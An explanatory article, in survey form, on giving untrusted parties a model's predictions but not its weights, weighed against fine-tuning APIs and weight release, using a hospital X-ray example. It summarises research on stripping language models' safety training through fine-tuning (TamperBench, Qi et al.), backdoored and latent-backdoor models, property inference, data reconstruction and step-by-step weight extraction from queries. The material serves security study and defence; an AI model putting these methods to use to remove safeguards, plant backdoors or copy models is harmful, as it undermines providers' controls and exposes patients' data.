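# Giving untrusted parties a model's predictions but not its weights

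## What does prediction-only access mean, and what does it assume?

Prediction-only access means that an organisation that has trained a machine-learning model lets other people send inputs to the model and read its outputs, but doesn't give them the model itself or any say in its training. Security researchers mostly call this black-box access. Organisations offer many of the best-known language models to the public this way, and credit bureaus do much the same with their scoring models. The arrangement appeals to an organisation that has a valuable or sensitive model and users it cannot vouch for. How well it protects the organisation depends on several assumptions about what those users can do.

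Suppose a hospital trains a model on the chest X-rays and diagnoses of its past patients, and a software firm wants to build that model into a product for clinics. The hospital has no particular reason to distrust the firm, but it cannot check on everyone who works there, so it keeps the model on its own server. The firm sends an X-ray and gets back a prediction such as "pneumonia, 78%". The hospital is the provider, which holds the model and answers queries, and the firm is the user. In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) use the same example of a prediction interface and assume that the person at the other end may be an "untrusted user".

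### Models, weights and queries

A model is a function from inputs to outputs. The simplest diagnostic model the hospital could build is a logistic regression, one of the model types that Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, studied. It takes a list x of measurements of a patient (age, temperature, a white-cell count) and computes

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + \beta)}}$$

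The model multiplies each measurement by its own number in the list w, adds up the products and the constant β, and converts the total to a probability between 0 and 1. The numbers in w and the constant β are the weights, so a model with 20 measurements has 21 weights. Training means searching for the weights that make the model's outputs best match the known diagnoses in a set of past cases, called the training data. A model that reads X-rays works on the same principle but has far more weights. The networks in the main experiments of Knolle and colleagues had about 1.5 million each, and large language models have billions.

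A query is one input a user sends, and the output is whatever the user gets back. The US standards agency NIST (2025) divides a model's life into a training stage and a deployment stage. A user with prediction-only access interacts with the model only in the deployment stage.

Someone who holds the weights has white-box access. They can run the model as often as they like, read every internal value, and compute gradients, which measure how the output would change if an input or a weight changed slightly. (NIST uses "white-box" more broadly, for an attacker who also knows the training data.) Ritchie, Tilbrook and colleagues call attackers who have the weights "sighted" and those who don't "blind" in *Machine learning models in trusted research environments*, a paper for managers of the secure facilities where researchers work on confidential records.

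The hospital also has a good reason to withhold the model's weights. Some kinds of model, such as support vector machines, store some of their training records, so releasing one would release patient data. And nobody can check millions of weights by hand for anything disclosive before a model is released. Keeping the model on a server seems to avoid both problems. *How to safely RELEASE-AI models* describes *RELEASE-AI*, a framework for models that researchers train in such facilities, and lists "restricted model access via secure query systems" among its recommended practices.

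### What the user can do

The firm doesn't have to send real X-rays. It can send noise, or the same scan repeatedly with a different patch blanked out each time, and it can choose each input based on all the answers so far. Dwork and Feldman (2018), in *Privacy-preserving Prediction*, define the setting to allow this adaptivity. They model the user as an algorithm that generates queries while interacting with the interface, and they require a privacy guarantee to hold for every such algorithm, including ones nobody has thought of yet. The hospital could restrict the inputs, for example by accepting only scans linked to a real patient, but that would make the service less useful to a firm that wants to test its product.

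The query budget is the number of inputs the provider will answer. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) separate it from the data budget, the number of distinct inputs the attacker has available. An outside firm may struggle to obtain chest X-rays but pay very little per query. It can then send each scan many times, which helps if the answers contain any randomness. A firm with more scans than queries has to choose the most informative scans. Libon and colleagues don't count anything the attacker computes on its own machines against a budget, since the provider controls only the interface.

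Outputs vary in how much information they reveal. Label-only output is just the answer, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Confidence scores are the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible answers. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit of information, while a probability printed to six decimal places can carry about twenty. Language models return text, and some services add log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word). Libon and colleagues use the term interface profile for the combination of the channels through which a user can send inputs, any processing the provider applies before replying, and the channels through which results come back. A defence that works under one profile may fail if the provider changes one component.

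The interface does not control what the user already knows. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) assumes an attacker who knows nothing about the model's architecture, weights or gradients. *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (2025) considers that case and also a "grey-box" attacker. This attacker knows which public model the provider started from, how the provider adapted it and how many training records it used, and also has another set of similar records for comparison. The grey-box attacker is probably closer to the hospital's situation, because hospitals publish papers about their models and those papers tend to report these details.

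### What the user may want

- The weights. Using queries to recover them is one form of model extraction.
- A copy of the behaviour. The other form of model extraction is to train a model of one's own, a surrogate, on the provider's answers; training one model on another's outputs is called distillation.
- The training data. Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in it, and training-data extraction means getting the model to output text or records from it.
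- A wrong answer. An evasion attack is an input that someone has altered so that the model misreads it.

Learning that a person's record was in a model's training data can reveal a diagnosis. Knolle and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts how well cancer immunotherapy will work. Everyone in its training data had cancer. Membership may be harmless for a model trained on the general population.

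Achieving one of these aims can also help an attacker achieve another. *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?': Ask 'Why?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) distinguishes theft, where the attacker wants to stop paying for the service, from reconnaissance, where the attacker copies the model to prepare another attack on it. For example, a fraudster might copy a bank's fraud detector to learn how to evade it. So a hospital has a reason to care about extraction even if it considers its model commercially worthless.

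### Six assumptions

For prediction-only access to protect the hospital against a hostile firm, roughly six things have to hold.

1. **The weights stay with the provider.** Part of this is ordinary computer security: nobody breaks in and copies the file. The less obvious part is that the firm cannot work the weights out from the answers. Tramèr and colleagues describe "an inherent assumption of secrecy" behind the prediction services of their day.

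2. **An answer reveals little beyond itself.** "Pneumonia, 78%" should inform the firm about the X-ray it sent and hardly at all about the patients in the training data. Dwork and Feldman concede that restricted access "may appear to pose no risk to individual privacy", and then dispute it. The standard way to make "little" precise is differential privacy, a mathematical bound, written with two numbers ε and δ, on how much one training record can change what an observer sees. A provider can seek that bound for the weights themselves (private training) or only for the answers (private prediction).

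3. **The provider can count queries and tie each one to a real party.** A limit of 10,000 queries means little if the firm can open fifty accounts. Resellers and gateways also relay traffic between providers and customers, as Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, point out, and then the provider may not know who is asking. Counting is no help against attacks that need few queries: the membership attack that Knolle and colleagues study needs only one query to the hospital's model.

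4. **The user cannot change the model.** In the taxonomy of NIST, query access is a separate capability from control of the training data and control of the model, and prediction-only access is supposed to grant the first without the other two. The separation is easy to lose by accident. If the hospital later retrains on the scans the firm submitted, the firm has gained some influence over training that nobody meant to give it.

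5. **The provider can withdraw access.** This is the great practical difference from publishing a model, which nobody can recall. But withdrawal only stops future queries. Whatever the firm has learned or copied by then, it keeps.

6. **Nothing leaks except the answers.** *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* makes this explicit: apart from queries, its attackers have no software or hardware access through which side-channel leaks could help them. A side channel is information carried by something other than the intended output, such as how long the server takes to respond.

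The provider controls some of these assumptions more than others. The hospital can largely choose to satisfy the fourth and fifth. Whether the answers reveal the weights or information about the patients depends on the model and on what the interface returns, so they could do so even if the hospital runs its server perfectly. The third and fifth also depend on each other, since the hospital can cut off only a party it can recognise.

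Some providers who hide a model don't attempt all six. Jagielski and Papernot include models that run on a user's own phone in the black-box setting, because the user sees only inputs and outputs. But a model on a phone can answer queries without the provider counting them, and the provider may have no easy way to withdraw the model.

### From prediction services to language-model APIs

Prediction-only access became a commercial product in the mid-2010s, when Amazon, Google, Microsoft and smaller companies such as BigML began selling machine learning as a cloud service. A customer uploaded a dataset, the company trained a model on it, and the customer then sent queries through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. Tramèr and colleagues reported that Amazon and Google offered only black-box access, so a hospital that had supplied all the data could not have downloaded the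 resulting model. On Google's service and BigML's, the customer could charge outsiders for predictions. At Google's minimum price of $0.50 per 1,000 queries, 100,000 queries cost $50, so price did little to limit the number of queries.

All but one of the five services that Tramèr and colleagues examined also returned confidence scores or similar information along with the label, and several accepted inputs with some fields left blank. The companies presumably did this to help honest customers, and it did help them. A clinician, for example, would want to know whether the model predicted "pneumonia" with 51% or 99% confidence.

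In June 2020, OpenAI launched an API that gave customers a different kind of interface, a general "text in, text out" one, to language models from the GPT-3 family (OpenAI, 2020). It gave three reasons for not releasing the models openly. They were revenue, the cost of running such large models, and the concern that "access cannot be adjusted" if harmful uses turn up after an open release. The third reason is the fifth assumption almost word for word. OpenAI limited the service to approved customers, reviewed applications before they went live, and said it would cut off uses such as harassment and spam. From launch, customers could also improve the model's performance on a task by training it on their own examples, so the fourth assumption never fully described the product.

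Providers have since narrowed some of these channels and opened others. Libon and colleagues note that log-probabilities were widely available early on and that many providers have restricted them because of extraction risks. Response prefill lets the user write the opening words of the model's answer. Anthropic removed it from Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 onwards, while DeepSeek supports it. OpenAI returns summaries of its o-series models' reasoning instead of the reasoning itself. "Black-box access" therefore covers several different interfaces, and anyone claiming that it is safe or unsafe needs to specify the provider and the date.

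Zhou and colleagues identify three ways in which language-model services differ from older prediction services. First, instructions and data travel in the same channel, as ordinary text. Second, the model is an asset to protect, but it could also be used against its own operator. Third, many customers share the same running system and hardware. The third difference matters for the sixth assumption, because one customer's activity can affect the response times that another customer sees.

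### Users who only query, and customers who supply training data

Zhou and colleagues reviewed 120 studies of language-model services and sorted the possible adversaries into six classes by the access they have.

| Adversary | Access | Typical aim |
|---|---|---|
| Query-only user | Text answers, sometimes log-probabilities or embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text), within a query budget | Extract the model or data, elicit prohibited behaviour, override a developer's instructions, exhaust resources |
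| Customization user | Upload of training data through the provider's API | Remove the model's safety training, implant a behaviour |
| Content injector | Control of web pages, documents or e-mails that the model will read | Hijack the task, steal or corrupt what the model handles, inflate costs |
| Side-channel observer | Timing on shared machines, or a view of encrypted traffic | Infer other customers' prompts or responses |
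| Provider or intermediary | Full view of prompts, outputs and serving configuration | Read customers' data, substitute a cheaper model, misreport usage |
| Supply-chain attacker | Control of training data, model files or loading software | Plant a backdoor, compromise the host machine |

The classes aren't ranked by strength, and one party can belong to several. The firm in the hospital example is a query-only user, but it may also be a side-channel observer if it rents space on the same hardware. Query-only users can carry out many of the known attacks, even though they look like the weakest class in the table. Of the 25 kinds of attack that Zhou and colleagues catalogue, 14 belong to this class, and researchers have tested at least one example of 11 of these on a production service.

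If the hospital lets the firm upload its own labelled X-rays and trains the model on them, the firm becomes a customization user, and the service is called a fine-tuning API. The weights stay on the hospital's server and the firm still sees only outputs, but the fourth assumption no longer holds, and the firm can now try to alter the model as well as learn about it. Transfer learning means training an existing model further for a new task. If the hospital instead gives the weights to a recipient who does this training, it can no longer count the recipient's queries or withdraw access.

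## What changes when the recipient retrains the model?

Suppose a small hospital wants a model that detects a rare lung disease, but it has X-rays from only a few dozen patients who have it. A network trained from scratch would learn very little from so few images. The larger hospital's pneumonia model can already pick out ribs, airways and cloudy patches of lung, so the small hospital asks for a copy to train further. *Model Inversion Attack against Transfer Learning* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar small hospital as its motivating example. The larger hospital is still the provider, but the small hospital is now a recipient, which means it gets a copy of the model rather than only the predictions a user gets.

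### How transfer learning works

A neural network computes its answer in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, applies a simple function to the results and passes them on. In an image model, the early layers respond to edges and textures and the later ones to larger patterns, and the last layer turns those patterns into a score for each possible answer. Most of this is useful for other tasks too. For a network with N layers, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, describe the usual procedure:

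1. The recipient copies the first N − 1 layers of the original model, weights included.
2. It adds a new last layer with one output for each answer in the new task.
3. It freezes the first K layers, so that training leaves their weights alone.
4. It trains the remaining N − K layers on its own data.

The recipient chooses K, the number of the model's N layers to keep fixed. If K = N − 1, it trains only the new last layer, and the copied layers act as a fixed feature extractor, which turns each image into a list of numbers for the new layer to classify. If K = 0, it trains every layer, and the copied weights serve only as a better starting point than random ones. Researchers often call the original model the teacher and the retrained model the student.

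The best number of layers to retrain depends on how similar the two tasks are. When Wang and colleagues retrained a face-recognition model to recognise 65 new people, they got 98.55% accuracy by training only the last layer and 75.85% by training all of them. When they turned a general image classifier into a flower classifier, training only the last layer gave 43.63% and training all of them gave 95.59%. Starting from an existing model can also greatly improve accuracy. With only ten photos of each of the 65 people, the retrained model reached 93.47%, while the same architecture trained from random starting weights did little better than guessing.

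### What the recipient gains

With the weights, the small hospital can compute gradients. A user who wants to know which slight change to an X-ray would flip the diagnosis has to send many altered copies and compare the answers, whereas the small hospital can calculate the direction of that change directly. (It is less clear how much the weights help someone who wants to know whose records were in the training data.)

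The recipient can also query its copy of the model as often as it likes without the provider seeing. A user who attacks a model through an interface leaves a record of every failed attempt, but a recipient can develop the attack privately and use only the finished version on the provider's own service.

The provider hands over the weights so that the recipient can change what the model does, and the recipient keeps its copy. A licence can forbid passing that copy on, but the provider still has to find out about any breach, and a lawsuit won't delete the copies. The weights are therefore about as secret as the least trustworthy recipient keeps them. Wang and colleagues note that an attacker could obtain a proprietary original by posing as a customer who wants to retrain it.

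A fine-tuning API avoids most of this because the provider does the training. The table compares the three arrangements on the six assumptions behind prediction-only access.

| Assumption | Prediction-only access | Fine-tuning API | Weights handed over |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights stay with the provider | Yes, unless the answers reveal them | Yes, unless the answers reveal them | No |
| An answer reveals little beyond itself | Depends on the model and the interface | Same, and the customer's uploaded data is now at risk too | Moot, since the recipient sees every internal value |
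| The provider can count queries and tie each one to a real party | Yes, if it can recognise its users | Yes, and it can log training jobs as well | No |
| The user cannot change the model | Yes | No, but the provider can screen the data and test the result | No, and the provider sees nothing |
| The provider can withdraw access | Yes | Yes, including access to the retrained version | No |
| Nothing leaks except the answers | Depends on the server | Depends on the server | Moot |

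Only one row changes outright between the first arrangement and the second. For language models, though, that row matters a lot.

### Safety training that retraining removes

Providers train language models to refuse some requests, such as those for help building a weapon. Fine-tuning changes the same weights that this training changed. In 2023, Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning API to remove the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo. According to Zhou and colleagues, this took 10 training examples and cost less than $0.20, and even harmless training data weakened the model's safety.

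GPT-3.5 Turbo is long out of date, and providers of fine-tuning APIs screen the data that customers upload, but researchers have since disguised harmful training data well enough to pass screening. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) sorts other defences by whether they act before, during or after retraining. A provider that does the training itself can harden the model beforehand, adjust the retraining as it happens, or repair the model afterwards. A provider that hands over the weights can only harden the model before releasing them.

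Researchers have proposed dozens of defences against this kind of retraining. According to a 2025 review by Casper and colleagues, cited by Hossain and colleagues, papers that propose defences often report that the safeguards survived thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training, but the best defences held for several hundred steps when other researchers attacked them.

Hossain and colleagues ran the attacks themselves on 21 models whose weights anyone can download, including five that other researchers had hardened. They tried nine kinds of tampering on each model and searched 40 settings of each kind for the most damaging one. They scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to how compliant, specific and convincing they were. An attack counted only if it lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by no more than a tenth.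 This limit matters because heavy retraining can wreck a model. Without it, the most successful attack on Qwen3-8B, a small Chinese model, cut its MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%, which would leave it of little use to a criminal.

Each of the 21 models exceeded 0.74 under its worst attack. The unhardened models with 7 to 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. Retraining on harmless data had a weaker effect. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, averaged 0.35 after harmless retraining and 0.85 after malicious retraining.

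Hardening mostly made no difference. The best of the five hardened models, made with a method called TAR, had a worst-case score 0.12 lower than the ordinary version's. But TAR had already cut the model's MMLU-Pro accuracy from about 45% to 18% before anyone tampered with it, so the comparison makes TAR look better than it is.

Some defences held against a much weaker attack, which used at most 64 training steps and data that was only 2% harmful. After Hossain and colleagues tuned the settings of one method, Booster, it reduced the score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength version of the same attack, neither of the two methods they tuned kept the score below 0.82. The weaker attack is a bit like what a customer could do through a fine-tuning API if the provider capped the training and filtered out most of the harmful data. Hardening may therefore be more useful for a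 model behind such an API than for one whose weights have been released.

Most of the 21 models are small by current standards. Hossain and colleagues also ran a less thorough test on two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion weights, which were just as easy to alter (0.86 and 0.93). They did not test keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start, which would leave less for retraining to uncover.

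The hospital needn't worry much about any of this, because an X-ray classifier has no refusals to remove. The hospital has more reason to worry about patients' images.

### Training images recovered from released weights

In *Vulnerability of Transfer-Learned Neural Networks to Data Reconstruction Attacks in Small-Data Regime*, Maciazek and Allison (2025) reconstructed training images from the weights of retrained models. These were the images used for retraining, so the small hospital risks exposing its own images if it publishes its retrained model.

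Their attacker knows the architecture and the released weights, the training procedure (including settings such as the learning rate, but not the random seed), and the number and kind of training images, but none of the images themselves. This makes the attack considerably more realistic than earlier ones of its type, which assumed the attacker already had all but one of the training images. The first two conditions are easy to meet when the original model is public and the training recipe is standard.

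The attacker collects similar images, draws many small training sets from them, and retrains the same original model on each. This pairs known sets of images with the weights they produced. The attacker then uses these pairs to train a second network to reconstruct images from weights, and gives it the weights that the small hospital released.

Measuring success takes some care. Maciazek and Allison count a reconstruction as successful if it lies within a set distance of at least one training image. An attacker could do well on that measure by ignoring the weights and always returning the same typical picture. If a random image has probability κ of lying within the set distance of that picture, the trick succeeds against a training set of N images with probability

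$$1 - (1 - \kappa)^N$$

With κ = 0.05 and N = 40, this is 87%, even though the attacker has learned nothing. So Maciazek and Allison also measure how often a reconstruction matches a training set unrelated to the model. The table gives the success rate when they set the distance so that these false matches happen 1% of the time.

| Images | Training set of 10 | Training set of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 43.1% | 5.2% |
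| Small photos of objects and animals (CIFAR-10) | 21.7% | 4.5% |
| Faces (CelebA) | 38.5% | 4.3% |

The attack works fairly well on ten images and barely works on forty. The images were at most 64 pixels across. A hospital that retrains on thousands of X-rays uses far more data than these experiments did, but people use transfer learning because they have little data, and there may be only ten positive cases of a rare disease. Private training can block the attack, but it lowers accuracy by 10 to 30 percentage points on sets this small. A user with prediction-only access could not run the attack directly, because it requires the weights as input.

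### What the recipient has to take on trust

The recipient also faces risks, because somebody else trained most of its model. For example, the model may contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, trained a classifier of US traffic signs that misread any sign with a small sticker on it. They then adapted it to Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting recipient would. They kept the layers that process the image, replaced the last three layers with new ones, and trained those on clean photos of Swedish signs. The new model was right on 74.9% of clean Swedish signs, compared with 72.7% for a model built the same way from an honest original, so an accuracy check would have raised no suspicion. On signs with the sticker, the backdoored model's accuracy fell to 61.6%, while the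 honest model's was 70.2%.

Retraining weakened the backdoor a lot. In the US model, an untargeted version of the attack had reduced average accuracy on signs with the trigger to 1.3%. But the neurons that detected the trigger were in the layers the recipient kept, and they still responded to it. Gu and colleagues then strengthened the backdoor by multiplying the weights that feed those neurons by 20 before release. This lowered accuracy to 45.1% on signs with the trigger and 68.3% on clean signs, though a careful recipient might have noticed the drop on clean signs.

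Later attackers planned for retraining from the start. *Regula Sub-rosa* (2019) introduced latent backdoors, which tie the trigger to an intermediate layer and to an answer that the original model doesn't yet have. Ye and colleagues explain that the recipient then activates the backdoor by retraining the model. The attack worked on models that recognise traffic signs, lab volunteers' irises and politicians' faces. Only one of the four defences that *Regula Sub-rosa* evaluates was effective, and it may reduce accuracy.

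Getting such a model to a recipient may not be hard. In 2017, Gu and colleagues looked at the Caffe Model Zoo, then a popular source of models for retraining. They found 22 listings with no checksum, a short code for verifying that a downloaded file is the right one. One well-liked model had a checksum that didn't match its file, and none of its 24 comments mentioned this. Shared models can also carry ordinary malware. Zhou and colleagues cite a scan of Hugging Face, a large public site for sharing models, that found 91 malicious models that run code on the recipient's machine as soon as it loads them.

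An attacker can also build an original model that reveals something about the recipient's training data. Say the attacker wants to know whether the small hospital's data includes any images of a particular person. Let *a* be one of the numbers that the copied layers output for an image, and let *w* be the weight in the recipient's first trainable layer that multiplies it, so that the layer computes z = wa + (other terms). The gradient that training uses to update *w* is

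$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z} \cdot a$$

where ℓ is the model's error on that image. If a = 0, the gradient is zero, and the image leaves *w* where it was. So the attacker trains the original to output zero in certain positions for every image except those of the target person. If the corresponding weights have moved by the end of the recipient's training, that person was in the data.

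Tian, Suya and colleagues (2023), in *Manipulating Transfer Learning for Property Inference*, tried this with face images. They measured success by AUC, here the probability that the attack ranks a model whose training data had the property above one whose data did not (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). When 10 of the recipient's 10,000 images had the property, the best attack had an AUC of at least 0.89 on all five tasks. When the original model had not been manipulated, the AUC was no more than about 0.65, even with 100 such images. The manipulation lowered the models' accuracy by less than one percentage point.

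Keeping the retrained weights secret doesn't fully protect the recipient. An attacker who could only query the retrained model got an AUC above 0.9 once 50 of the 10,000 images had the property. The attacker must choose the property before releasing the original model and know which layers the recipient will keep, though in practice there are only a few sensible options. A recipient could detect the basic attack by looking for suspicious zeros, but Tian and colleagues then built a version without them. This version lost some accuracy, and standard anomaly detectors flagged under 10% of the affected images in nearly all settings.

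### Which model is answering?

Unlike a recipient who has the weights file, a user with prediction-only access can't check which model is producing the answers, and a provider or reseller could save money by quietly substituting a cheaper one. In mid-2024, Gao and colleagues audited nine companies that sold access to four of Meta's Llama models. Meta publishes the weights of these models, so they could compare each service's answers with those of the published weights. The answers followed a different distribution at 11 of 31 endpoints (roughly, one model at one company), according to Zhou and colleagues.

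A difference like this doesn't prove fraud. For instance, a company might have stored the weights at lower precision to make the model cheaper to run. But customers who thought they were getting the original model were getting something else, and they couldn't tell from an individual answer.

Gao and colleagues' method, model equality testing, sends the same prompts to the service and to a local copy of the reference weights, then tests statistically whether both sets of answers could come from the same distribution. With an average of ten answers per prompt, its median power against various kinds of alteration was 77.4%, so it would detect a typical one about three times in four. Cai and colleagues found that tests based on the text of the answers need many queries, and that tests based on log-probabilities can flag harmless numerical differences between machines as a change of model.

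Model equality testing works only if somebody has released the weights. When the provider keeps them secret, a user can compare this month's answers with last month's and notice a change, but can't tell whether the original model was the one promised. The provider could prove cryptographically which model it ran. One system, zkLLM, does this for models of up to 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes per proof, which is slow. Like the other proof systems that a closed provider could use, it also requires the provider's cooperation.

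### When the retrained model is itself offered for queries

If the small hospital puts its retrained model on a server for clinics to query, it becomes a provider with weights to protect. But if it started from a public model and froze most of the layers, most of its weights are already on the internet, and only the last layer or so is secret. Hallaji, Razavi-Far and Saif (2022), in *Federated and Transfer Learning*, point out that there are now two sets of training data to attack, the original model's and the recipient's.

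An attacker who wants to exploit this first has to find out which original the hospital used. Wang and colleagues did so with specially prepared images. If the hospital retrained only the last layer, its model computes

$$S(x) = W \cdot T(x) + B$$

where T(x) is the list of features from the copied layers, and W and B are the weights of the new layer. The attacker has a copy of each candidate original, and can therefore compute an image for which that candidate's features are all close to zero. If the hospital used that candidate, the first term vanishes, the output is just B, and the scores come out unusually even. The scores stay as uneven as usual if it used a different one. This correctly matched all seven retrained models in the experiment to their originals, but it needs confidence scores.

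Chen, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning*, identified the right original for all 126 retrained models they tested, using only the labels those models returned. For each candidate original, they took ordinary photos and paired each with a synthetic image that produces nearly the same features in that candidate. A model that uses the candidate's layers will usually give both images the same label, and other models will do so less often. Fifty pairs per candidate were enough, or 700 queries for seven candidates, which would have cost 35 cents at Google's minimum price in 2016.

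The method's accuracy fell to 66% when the recipient had discarded the original's last two blocks of layers, and it also tended to fall as the recipient retrained more layers. When the true original wasn't among the candidates, the attack still wrongly identified one of them as the original for 5 of 18 models. Language models can be identified from their responses too. Zhou and colleagues describe a tool, LLMmap, that distinguishes 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy in eight exchanges. The original's provider can also use fingerprinting to catch recipients that break licence terms.

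Once the attacker knows the original, they can use it to build inputs that fool the retrained model. Wang and colleagues take a source image x_s, say a photo of one person, and a target image x_t of another. They then look for an altered image x′ that solves

$$\min_{x'} \; D\big(T_K(x'),\, T_K(x_t)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x', x_s) < P$$

Here T_K(x) is the output of the last frozen layer, D measures the distance between two such outputs, d measures how different two images look, and P is a limit small enough that people don't notice the change. Later layers receive only layer K's output. So if the altered photo of the first person produces the same output there as the second person's photo, the model gives both the same answer, whatever the hospital's secret layers contain. The calculation took about two minutes per image on one graphics card and required no queries to the retrained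 model.

| Task | Layers that the recipient trained | Model gives the attacker's chosen answer | Model gives any wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Last of 16 | 92.6% | 100% |
| Irises | Last of 16 | 95.9% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | Last 6 of 16 | 43.7% | 95.35% |
| Flowers | All 50 | 1.1% | 37.25% |

The four tasks also differ in their architectures and in how much alteration Wang and colleagues allowed, so the table doesn't establish that retraining every layer solves the problem. Other work is less reassuring. *Renofeation* (2020) found that an attack designed for models with only a retrained last layer could also fool models that the recipient had fine-tuned end to end. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2020), Zhang, Song and colleagues found that adversarial inputs transfer better from an original model to its fine-tuned descendant than between separately trained models. The attack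 in *Headless Horseman* (2020) used only the shared feature extractor and reduced an image classifier's accuracy by over 40%.

*Renofeation* found that models trained from random weights were much more robust, but often much less accurate. Retraining even a few extra layers may cause a large loss of accuracy if the recipient has little data. When Wang and colleagues had 50 photos per person instead of 90, training two more layers of the face model dropped its accuracy to 19.1%, while training only the last layer still gave 97.69%. Recipients with the least data are therefore the most exposed to this attack, and they also have the most reason to use transfer learning.

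Knowing the original model can also help an attacker reconstruct an input from the retrained model's output. Ye and colleagues consider an attacker who sees the small hospital's output for a patient, which might be just a list of numbers, and wants to recover the X-ray. The attacker has the original model and fewer than ten examples of each class in the hospital's data, and never queries the hospital's model. The researchers report recovering highly recognisable images, though they tested the method on faces and handwritten digits, not X-rays.

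The small hospital's service reveals less about the larger hospital's patients, whose X-rays trained the original model. Liew and Takahashi (2020) tested the equivalent for faces in *FaceLeaks*. They trained a model on photos of 8,631 people, retrained its last layer to recognise 20 others, and then used the retrained model's confidence scores to guess whether a given person had been among the 8,631. With single photos, they did barely better than chance (AUC 0.51). With 50 photos of each person, they could measure how the scores varied from photo to photo, which raised the AUC to 0.62. With an interface that returned the original model's feature vectors, lists of 512 numbers, they reached 0.71. Both higher figures assume that the attacker already knows whether many other people were in the original training data. The retrained model therefore leaks some information about that data, but an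 attacker would need many photos and would still often be wrong.

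## Can a user recover the weights from the predictions?

A user can recover the weights of a simple model, often within minutes. The best published attack on a commercial large language model recovered one layer, and it relied on interface features that providers have since changed. Small neural networks fall in between, and how much a user can recover depends mostly on how many layers the network has and how much information each prediction contains.

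### Solving for the weights of a simple model

Anyone who receives a probability p from the hospital's logistic regression can undo the model's last step by taking the log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot x + \beta$$

The user knows x and p, so each answer gives one linear equation in the unknown weights. A model with d measurements has d + 1 weights, and Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that d + 1 random queries are therefore almost always enough. Take a model with two measurements, w = (2, −1) and β = 0.5. Three well-chosen queries give the weights with hardly any algebra:

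| Input | Probability returned | Log-odds | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.50 | β = 0.50 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.50 | w₁ = 2.50 − 0.50 = 2.00 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.50 | w₂ = −0.50 − 0.50 = −1.00 |

Rounding the answers to two decimals doesn't help the provider much. The user then sees 0.62, 0.92 and 0.38, whose log-odds are about 0.49, 2.44 and −0.49, and gets weights of 1.95 and −0.98. A few more queries would reduce the error.

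With label-only output, the user learns only whether w · x + β is positive or negative. But they can find where the label flips. The model above outputs "yes" at (0, 0) and "no" at (0, 1), so the user tries the midpoint, keeps whichever half contains the flip, and repeats. With twenty queries, the user can locate the flip, at (0, 0.5), to about one part in a million. A similar search along the other axis finds a flip at (−0.25, 0). Since w · x + β = 0 at both points, w₁ = 4β and w₂ = −2β.

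That determines the ratios between the weights but not their overall size. Weights of (2, −1) with β = 0.5 give the same label for every input as weights of (4, −2) with β = 1, and differ only in how confident the model is. Returning only labels therefore means the user needs more queries and can't see the model's confidence, but the user can still copy its yes-or-no decisions exactly.

Tramèr and colleagues tried their attacks on commercial services, using models they had trained in their own accounts. On Amazon's service, they extracted one logistic regression with 650 queries in 70 seconds and another with 1,485 queries in 149 seconds. They spent most of that time waiting for replies. The copies matched the originals on every input tested.

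BigML's models were decision trees, which apply a series of tests to the input and give an answer at the end of each path. A tree has no equation to solve, so the attacker uses the confidence score, which usually identifies the path that produced it. The attacker changes one measurement at a time and watches for a new score, which means the input has crossed into another branch. This took 1,150 queries for one tree and 4,013 queries over 35 minutes for another. Without confidence scores, Tramèr and colleagues still made copies of several kinds of model that agreed with the originals on over 99% of the input space, but they needed up to 100 times more queries.

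These results also apply to some much larger models. Suppose the small hospital retrains only the last layer of a public image model to give a yes-or-no diagnosis. An outsider who has identified the public model can compute the copied layers' features for any image. The only secret part is the last layer, which is a logistic regression on those features. If there are 512 features, the outsider would normally be able to recover that layer from 513 answers with precise confidence scores.

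### Finding the bends in a neural network

The weights of a network trained from scratch are harder to recover, because the output isn't a linear function of them. The best-developed attacks exploit a common design in which each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a function called ReLU. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network of such neurons is piecewise linear, so if a user moves the input along a straight line and plots the output, the graph consists of straight segments joined at bends. At each bend, some neuron switches on or off. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) calls an input at which a neuron switches a critical point.

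Suppose one neuron computes max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5), and the network multiplies the result by 3 in the output. When the neuron is on, it adds 6 to the output's slope in the x₁ direction and −3 to the slope in the x₂ direction; when off, it adds nothing. The user measures both slopes just before and just after the bend where the neuron switches on or off, then subtracts. The rest of the network has the same slopes on both sides, so it cancels, leaving (6, −3) or (−6, 3).

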